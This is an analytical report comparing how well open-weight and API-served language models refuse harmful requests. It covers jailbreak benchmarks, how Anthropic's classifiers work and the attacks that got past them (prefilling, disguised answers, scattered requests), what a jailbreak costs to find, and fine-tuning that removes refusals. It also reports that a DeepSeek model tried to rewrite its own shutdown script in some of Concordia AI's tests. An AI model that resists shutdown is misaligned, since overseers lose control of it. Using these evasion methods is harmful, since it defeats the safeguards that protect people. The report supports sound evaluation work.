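The natural conclusion from gpt-oss is that some developers make models that refuse and others don't. FlagEval's table supports this only in part. Its seven open-weight models come from four developers, and one can calculate how much of the variation lies between those developers:

share = Σ n_d (m_d − m)² / Σ (xᵢ − m)²

Here xᵢ is each model's rate, m is the average of all seven, m_d is the average for one developer, and n_d is the number of models from that developer. A share of 100% would mean each developer's models all have the same rate, and 0% would mean the developers' averages are the same. The share is 63% for plain requests and 37% for jailbreaks.

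Both figures are weak evidence. Sorting seven models at random into groups of these sizes would give a share of 50% on average, and two of the developers have only one model each, so they can't show any variation within a developer. The calculation mainly shows that Alibaba's models differ widely from one another, with jailbreak rates from 4.2% to 63.5%, nearly the full range in the table.

Much of that spread comes from improvement over time. The first version of Qwen3-235B gave harmful answers to 63.5% of the jailbreak prompts, while the July 2025 version, which is the same size, did so for 17.7%. On plain requests, the rate fell from 30.0% to 9.2%. With reasoning turned off, the first version still gave harmful answers to 56.2% of the jailbreak prompts, so reasoning doesn't explain its poor result. Alibaba seems to have changed the training between the two versions.

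DeepSeek's models also vary in how reliably they refuse harmful requests. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, a sibling tuned for difficult reasoning problems. V3.2 gave harmful answers to 0.3% of direct requests and 9.6% of those with a jailbreak. For Speciale the rates were 11.7% and 45.3%. Although the two models come from the same developer and generation, they differ under jailbreaks by almost as much as R1-0528 and gpt-oss do in FlagEval's test. Huawei and Zhejiang University have also made DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of R1 that they say blocks nearly all common threats, according to Ticong. This is the makers' own claim, but it fits the evidence from the distilled models that R1's refusals could be improved.

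Broader scores can obscure these differences. *aiXamine* (2026) gives each model an overall score for safety, security and privacy, averaged over nine categories, and gpt-oss-120b (78.7), GPT-4o (78.0) and R1 (76.9) score almost the same. FlagEval's 96 prompts are more useful for choosing a model by its refusals: R1's May update failed 38 of them and gpt-oss-120b failed none. The distilled versions of R1 score noticeably lower even in the *aiXamine* average, with an eight-billion-parameter Llama version at 50.9.

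## Does serving a model through an API make it robust?

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can add defences that a publisher of weights cannot enforce. The best of these stop most known jailbreaks, at least for the few subjects they cover, and cost little to run. But an API only makes these defences possible, and some large companies still serve models that an attacker can break for less than $300.

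### What a provider controls

Besides screening requests and answers, a provider decides which parts of the model's input customers can write. For example, an API can block prefilling, in which the user writes the start of the model's answer. DeepSeek's official API allowed prefilling when Struppek and colleagues attacked V4-Pro. It also let them write the system message, which holds standing instructions that a model tends to give more weight than a user's question. Someone running a downloaded copy controls all the text the model reads, so the developer can't block either one.

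A provider can also watch for repeated jailbreak attempts and close the account. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its tests, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average against Astra (1/0.014) and about 18 against Gemini. The provider of an API can see the failed requests and may act long before an attempt succeeds.

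That protection depends on the provider noticing misuse. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office in spring 2026. Investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with violence and with damaging infrastructure. All four refused at first, but the investigators persisted and, in under 12 hours per platform, got information from each that the office judged viable for planning an attack.

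Finally, a provider can patch a weakness for every customer at once. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect jailbreaks copied word for word from public sources to work less well than adapted ones, because providers patch widely circulated jailbreaks. The same technique often still works when reworded. Even a jailbreak that had circulated on social media still worked through DeepSeek's API.

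Patching also requires someone to report the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that companies' reporting channels are inconsistent and their confidentiality agreements restrictive. Researchers may break a company's usage policy just by looking for jailbreaks. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed severity ratings for jailbreaks, like those for software vulnerabilities. The ratings would consider how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). They could help companies decide what to fix first.

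When the developer of an open-weight model patches its own API, the fix reaches only one of the many services that host the model. The AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis covers 103 commercial endpoints for just six open-weight models in its *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026). Each host would have to add its own filter, and private copies would remain unchanged.

### How Anthropic trains a filter

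Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) are among the best-documented filters. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted topics. The chemical weapons version permits explaining school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training then writes questions on every topic, with both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples, wrap some of them in known jailbreaks, and have a model invent new attacks. They also add ordinary harmless text, which, together with the list of permitted topics, teaches the classifiers what to allow. R1's distilled models did not learn this from refusal datasets made only of harmful prompts.

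The researchers fine-tune two smaller language models on this data. One reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. DeepSeek's filter reviews an answer after it is finished, when the user may already have read it.

Stopping an answer is irreversible, so by the later part of training, the output classifier's estimate after T tokens is the highest it has reached so far:

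p(harmful) = max σ(z_τ), for τ = 1, …, T

Here z_τ is the classifier's raw score after token τ, and σ converts it into a probability. A confident mistake anywhere in a harmless answer therefore counts heavily against the classifier, just as it would matter to a user whose answer was cut off.

### Attack success with and without the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on jailbreaks that used techniques left out of the classifiers' training. 86% of these attempts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, compared with fewer than 5% when the classifiers were added.

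The two figures show that the filter accounts for nearly all of this Claude version's resistance to these attacks. Outsiders have no such pair of figures for o1. The 86% happens to match R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own test, but that doesn't make the two models equally weak. Anthropic's attacks concerned only ten questions about chemical weapons, and the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on a model without safety training.

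Cisco's results suggest the opposite. Claude failed on 36% of requests, while R1 failed on all of them. Around that time, Sharma and colleagues wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most commonly deployed with only its safety training to protect it. If Cisco tested it that way, most of Claude's 64-point lead came from the model itself. Claude's training seems to have helped against Cisco's attack but very little against Anthropic's.

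The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%, a substantial expense for a company with millions of users.

Anthropic's better-known result comes from human attacks on an earlier prototype. The company invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all questions in a subject, and offered up to $15,000 for it. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of the attacks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. Many of the best attempts scored points with long, rambling answers that weren't very useful.

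That prototype would have refused about 44% of Anthropic's normal chatbot traffic, so no company could have sold it. The usable version refused less often and did well in automated tests, but people hadn't attacked it in the same way.

### A cheaper successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported two kinds of attack that got past the first design. One scattered the request through benign text, and the other disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question.

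Such disguises also make the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could be jailbroken without a disguise and kept nearly all of its ability. A good filter can therefore reduce the harm from successful attacks by forcing attackers to use disguises, but attack success rates don't measure this benefit.

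The researchers replaced the input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the question. This was safer but cost 50% more than the first design. To save money, they put a cheap check in front of it. The final version uses a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude already computes while writing. Running the probe costs almost nothing. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their raw scores:

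z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe and the classifier make fairly different mistakes, so they work better together than either does alone.

The table compares the designs. A serious weakness is an attack that, on more than five of eight target questions, got answers at least half as detailed as an unfiltered model's.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attackers' queries | Normal traffic refused |
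|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is impressive. If the rebuilt first design used about as much compute as the original, the final version adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run Claude. The drop in refusals is smaller than it looks in the paper's introduction, which compares the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38%. The rebuilt first design's rate was only 0.073%.

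The gain in security is also uncertain, because attackers found so few weaknesses in any version. At the first design's rate, they would have found between three and four in 198,000 queries, so finding only one could partly be luck. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version before it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

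Both generations were built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't cover requests for phishing emails, so only Claude's own training and whatever other safeguards Anthropic runs apply to those.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard compares how well companies use these defences. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested four API-served models on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Half were technical questions that experts had checked for a plausible innocent purpose. The other half were less technical but plainly malicious.

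The testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. A program picked 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester built another 500. To save money, the testers tried each attack on a few requests first and ran only the promising ones on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

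| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The price is the average amount an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak by searching at random with FAR.AI's toolkit. It assumes the attacker already has the toolkit but uses no skill in choosing attacks. A skilled attacker might need to try only one or two combinations, since 77% of the expert's combinations were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates that finding a jailbreak for Grok by random search cost $24 for cyberattacks alone.

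The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound that depends partly on how much testing FAR.AI did. With no successes in 1,000 random attacks, up to about 0.3% of such attacks could still be universal. Testing more attacks without a success would have raised the figure, even with the same models.

The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Three automated judges had to agree that an answer was harmful, and a check against 600 human labels found that they missed 23.6% of real successes while wrongly flagging 2.3% of failures. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack that truly worked on a share t of requests would appear to work on

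0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

For this to exceed 75%, t would have to be above 98%. The errors can't be quite so even, because the judges missed a third of the successes in biology and the testers still found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, an earlier model. But the judges were clearly more likely to miss a working jailbreak than to count a failed one as a success. A few successes against Claude and GPT might have been missed in the same way.

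A more important limit is that Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance. They left out methods that adapt to the model's replies, which they say can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The government investigators who got information from all four chatbots that spring had kept trying after each refusal. Although the models and requests were different, their success is a good reason not to treat the zeros for Claude and GPT as proof of safety.

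Grok's result has some independent support. The security company F5 also gave Grok 4.5 the lowest score on its August board, 45.20, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3 (F5 Labs, *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*). A company's new release can evidently be less secure than the one it replaced, even when both are served in the same way.

FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found already has a published defence in use at another company. xAI and Google could screen requests, monitor reasoning and patch techniques just as Anthropic and OpenAI can. In FAR.AI's tests, the xAI and Google models also refused almost all of the chemistry and explosives requests without a jailbreak, as did DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Against public jailbreak techniques, then, Grok 4.5 performed more like those open-weight models than like Claude Fable 5.

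### Testing each model as an attacker would find it

On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that deliberately tests models under unequal conditions, to simulate how a motivated person could use each one. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the index sends requests for proprietary models to their makers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally, without filters.

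The index combines five tests. Four adapt existing public evaluations, including FORTRESS, for which Scale Labs reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score. The fifth applies common jailbreak techniques. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. Without the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would rank first. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, which avoids much of the dispute over whether a model should have refused.

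These conditions are right for judging what a motivated user can obtain. Testing every model with a filter would make open-weight models look safer than they are, because a fraudster running one won't install a filter. The index may still overstate the safety of open-weight models, because someone with the weights can also retrain them.

The same scores can mislead readers about which developer trained its model better. Suppose an API-served system refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and an open-weight model refuses 70. If a filter blocked 40 of those 90 before they reached the API-served model, the model refused 50 of the remaining 60. Without the filter, it might have refused from 50 to 90 of the original 100, so it could be worse than the open-weight model or much better.

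Artificial Analysis separates refusals by the API from refusals by the model, so this range can at least be calculated. We still can't tell how the model would have responded to the blocked requests, and that can matter a lot. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have looked very safe if tested with its classifiers but badly trained without them.

The index is also a poor guide for a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter. Such a company should test the whole system it intends to offer. A proprietary model is not necessarily the safer choice, since FAR.AI's results for Grok and Gemini show that API-served models can fall far short of the best. In Gray Swan's public jailbreaking contest in November 2026, however, an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Terra, was the hardest of 24 to break, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest. Attacks succeeded in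 0.3% of attempts on the OpenAI model and 11.4% on Nvidia's.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should publish results both with and without their safeguards. Results with safeguards show customers and regulators how the service will behave, while results without them show how well the developer trained the model and what a thief would get by stealing the weights.

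## What threats do developers have in mind when they publish weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to build any protections into those weights. Which protections are worth building depends on who the developer expects to misuse the model. Refusals may stop someone who asks for malware on a whim and gives up after one try, but they won't stop a criminal group whose engineer knows how to retrain a model.

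DeepSeek, OpenAI and Moonshot have prepared for different kinds of misuse, and their preparations don't always match what they have written about the risks.

### Do refusals matter if anyone can train them away?

Researchers have repeatedly found that a small amount of further training can remove most of an open-weight model's refusals while leaving its other abilities largely intact. If anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals, teaching an open-weight model to refuse looks like wasted effort. Safety would then depend on deployers filtering what customers send and receive, or on limiting what the model learns, since no jailbreak can extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

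But most people who use an open-weight model never retrain it. Hosting companies and the programs that run models on laptops generally use the weights as published. If a business builds a chatbot on a hosted copy of R1 and forgets to add a filter, R1's own refusals are the only protection.

How much the refusals achieve depends on who is trying to misuse the model. Suppose a share q of would-be misusers run a version without refusals, and the refusals stop a share r of everyone else. The share of misuse prevented is then

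(1 − q) · r

If r is 80%, refusals prevent 72% of misuse when q is 10%, but only 8% when q is 90%.

q can rise without anyone learning to train models. One person can remove the refusals and upload the result, as Hartford does openly with his uncensored models, and a fraudster then only has to download the modified model instead of the original. The point about ordinary users is therefore much stronger for impulsive misuse than for planned misuse.

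The value of refusals also depends on the type of harm. Stopping 72% of attempts to write phishing emails would be well worth the effort. But the few people able to act on instructions for a biological weapon are also likely to be among the most able to remove refusals, and a single success could be catastrophic.

A developer also cannot recall a model once the files have spread. Developers therefore have good reason to get refusals right before release, but also not to rely on them, because attackers can keep working on the same weights for years.

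For some models, retraining is hardly necessary. A few lines of text overcame nearly all the refusals of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### DeepSeek's advice to deployers

DeepSeek knew that both jailbreaks and fine-tuning were risks. The ethics statement in *DeepSeek-R1* warns about fine-tuning. It also says that a jailbreak could extract plans for making explosives, for example, and that R1's reasoning could make such plans more workable.

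DeepSeek advises deployers to add a filter, but this addresses only misuse by a deployer's customers. The ethics statement comes from the later version of the paper, so it is weak evidence of what DeepSeek had in mind when it published the weights in January 2025.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. OpenAI argues in the model card that anyone assessing an open release should test the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

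*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous subjects, biology and cybersecurity, a procedure called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning, with web browsing available to the model. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises with a hidden piece of text to find. They then compared these versions with other open-weight and API-served models.

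Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" capability level in both subjects. It might have slightly raised the biological capability available from open-weight models, but it did not advance it substantially. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release the model.

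This is a better test for judging an open release than an attack success rate because it doesn't assume that the refusals will survive. OpenAI also used its own training system, which is much better than what most attackers could manage. But "worst case" is too strong a name. The study covers only two subjects and the training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when better methods exist. OpenAI ran the study itself and did not release the retrained versions, so nobody outside the company can examine them directly.

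OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to refuse, and the model resisted FlagEval's ready-made jailbreaks. The company evidently prepared for ordinary users as well as for experts who would modify the weights.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce its model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities after noticing that this ability improved steadily as it scaled up the later stages of training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

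Moonshot then compared the released model with a similar version that had kept the security data. The test used recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the target run code the model chose. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released one on 81.0%.

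Removing the data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%, but the released model still solved four tasks in five and did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3. Some of this ability likely came from K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept what K3 had learned about security. General coding skill probably accounts for much of the rest, since finding a vulnerability requires the same understanding of software as fixing one.

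The 81% is more worrying if the tasks were hard. K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on ExploitBench. K3.1 Pro is a stronger model, but Moonshot's tasks may also be easier than ExploitBench's, partly because of the hints.

Moonshot's stated aim for K3.1 Pro, AsiaOne reports, was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to make the model harmless. The company reported that the model remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. This is plausible given an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), that two earlier open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

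Moonshot's standard therefore allows a dangerous ability to appear in open weights as soon as it has been available from a closed model for a few months. Somebody with suitable data could also try to train the removed skills back in. This should be harder than training away a refusal, because it means teaching the model something, but Maier describes no test of how much harder. Data removal still has one clear advantage over refusals, because a jailbreak can't restore knowledge the model doesn't have.

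### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy treats offering a model online and publishing its weights as separate decisions. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that approval for one does not cover the other, because DeepSeek's filters don't come with the weights.

The policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. In each area, DeepSeek tests what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading models overall, and assigns it to a tier. The conditions below come mainly from 程 (2026),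 *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

| Tier | Level in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, tests without a filter, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
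| L3 | At or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the committee |

A red-line analysis estimates how close the remaining risk is to a level DeepSeek considers unacceptable. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that every model DeepSeek plans to publish, whatever its tier, must be tested without the filter. If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

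This is a big change from advising deployers to add a filter, and an outside evaluation shows why it matters. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a safety organisation, to assess a version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. ChinaTechNews reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of Concordia's tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Approval based only on the online service would have missed most of that behaviour.

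The weakest part of the policy is that its tiers depend on other companies' models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 belongs in L2. Once DeepSeek publishes it, the best open-weight score is 65, so a new model that scores 64 falls into L1, though it would have been L2 before the release. A careless release by any other developer has the same effect. A red-line analysis could catch this drift because it doesn't depend on what rivals have published, but the conditions for L1 don't include one.

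Refusals also have little effect on a model's tier. A model that complies with almost every jailbreak can still be L1 if a more capable open-weight model exists. That makes some sense for weights that anyone can retrain, since retraining can remove refusals much more easily than it can add capabilities. But the published accounts don't mention any test in which DeepSeek retrains a model to cause harm, as OpenAI did. Running a model without its filter shows what an ordinary downloader gets, but may greatly understate what a skilled attacker could get by retraining it.

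DeepSeek will also assess its own models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from teams such as management, legal, product and safety, and it may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that release them. But it also says that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether a model only just passed.

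### What Chinese rules require models to refuse

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require generated content to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of the state or separatism, endangers national security, or harms the country's image. The ban also covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information.

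A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, turned these principles into tests. A provider must write at least 500 questions that its service should refuse, and the service must refuse at least 95% of them. These questions cover 17 risks under two headings, violations of core socialist values and discrimination. The provider must also write at least 500 questions that the service should answer, including some about China's politics and history, and the service may refuse no more than 5% of them. The standard also recommends a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords, which may be why DeepSeek's filter starts with a keyword check.

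The standard mentions malware and biological and chemical weapons only as longer-term risks to watch, and it doesn't set a refusal rate for them.

R1's behaviour fits these rules quite well, at least for politics. The political refusals that *R1dacted* documented are in the weights, and in China Unicom's test R1 refused 94% of questions involving violations of values, just below the standard's 95% threshold. The same threshold applies to discrimination, but R1 refused only 32% of those questions. China Unicom didn't use the official questions, and DeepSeek's filter may help its online service meet the threshold. Even so, DeepSeek seems to have trained R1 much harder on politics than on discrimination.

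The rules apply to public services in China, so they didn't require a copy of R1 running in Montreal to refuse anything. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) also mentions exemptions for open-source AI in China's system of filing models before deployment. The simplest explanation for the downloaded model's political refusals is that DeepSeek used the same weights for its own service in China.

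### Different priorities or different law?

The law explains the political refusals fairly well, but not why R1 was so willing to help with malware. The law did not stop DeepSeek from training R1 to refuse malware requests, and the political refusals show that DeepSeek could build reliable refusals into the weights when it had a strong enough reason.

Other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba with its later Qwen3 models and Z.ai with GLM-5.2, did better under the same law. That law therefore left developers considerable freedom to set their own priorities.

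Some companies outside China also have weak safety practices. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The index grades companies' overall safety practices rather than their models' refusals, but it is good evidence that nationality doesn't explain poor safety.

The law may also have influenced the newer measures. About a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding vulnerabilities. A week is too short for Moonshot to have removed the data and retrained the model in response, but it may have expected the rules. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging approach in which developers would release basic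 capabilities freely, submit frontier capabilities to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models inside China. DeepSeek's three tiers look rather similar. The company may have reached the same conclusion as its government, or it may be trying to show that it can regulate itself.

### What developers state and what we can only infer

The table separates the threats that developers have described from assumptions that would explain their behaviour. Those in the last column are guesses.

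| Release | Stated by the developer | Inferred from what it did |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jailbreaks and fine-tuning can defeat the model's protections | Political answers in China worried DeepSeek more than help with malware |
| gpt-oss | A malicious party could fine-tune the model | Many users will never alter the weights, so refusals are still worth training |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights could extend the frontier of hacking ability | Refusals alone won't contain that ability |
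| DeepSeek's future models | Filters don't accompany downloaded weights | Retraining by a skilled attacker is a less urgent concern |

R1's weak refusals are consistent with a hurried release, but they don't show who was in a hurry or why. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* argues that DeepSeek sacrificed protections for the sake of the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence, but a small company trying to catch up with OpenAI would have had enough reason of its own to rush.

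A developer's silence about safety testing is also hard to interpret. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* complained that the company did not appear to have tested the model for safety before release. A few months earlier, however, Digitimes had relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. The experts it cites say Chinese companies tend to keep such information private to avoid damaging confidence in the market. If they are right, DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 without publishing the results, but that would not have helped customers who wanted to know whether the model was safe.

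Public promises are equally unreliable evidence of the threats developers have in mind. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described safety commitments by DeepSeek and other Chinese firms in the month DeepSeek released R1.

### The best case for publishing weights

In its policy, DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and innovation, allow outsiders to inspect how a model behaves, and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. It also argues that they reduce dependence on a few closed systems, any of which could fail. Commercial and national interests are involved too, though that doesn't make these arguments wrong. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as partly a way to offset its shortage of computing power.

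The strongest argument for publishing weights is that it allows outside research. Access to the weights let Yong and Bach trace how excuses in a model's reasoning led it to comply, and let Wang and colleagues repair the distilled versions of R1. Outsiders can't do this kind of work on o1 because its weights aren't public.

Moonshot argues that open-weight models can help security because organisations can use them to check their own software, including old programs that rarely receive a security review, without sending the code to another company. If attackers will have similar tools within months anyway, defenders may be better off having them too. Closed models don't necessarily keep those tools from attackers in the meantime, since FAR.AI could jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply.

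Open release is easiest to defend where attackers and defenders need the same ability. A model that finds a security hole in a program can help the program's owner close it, although many owners will be slow to install the fix. Biological weapons are different, because knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't give anyone a vaccine. A model's knowledge of biology may therefore make its open release indefensible even if its hacking ability doesn't, so DeepSeek is right to rate each area separately.
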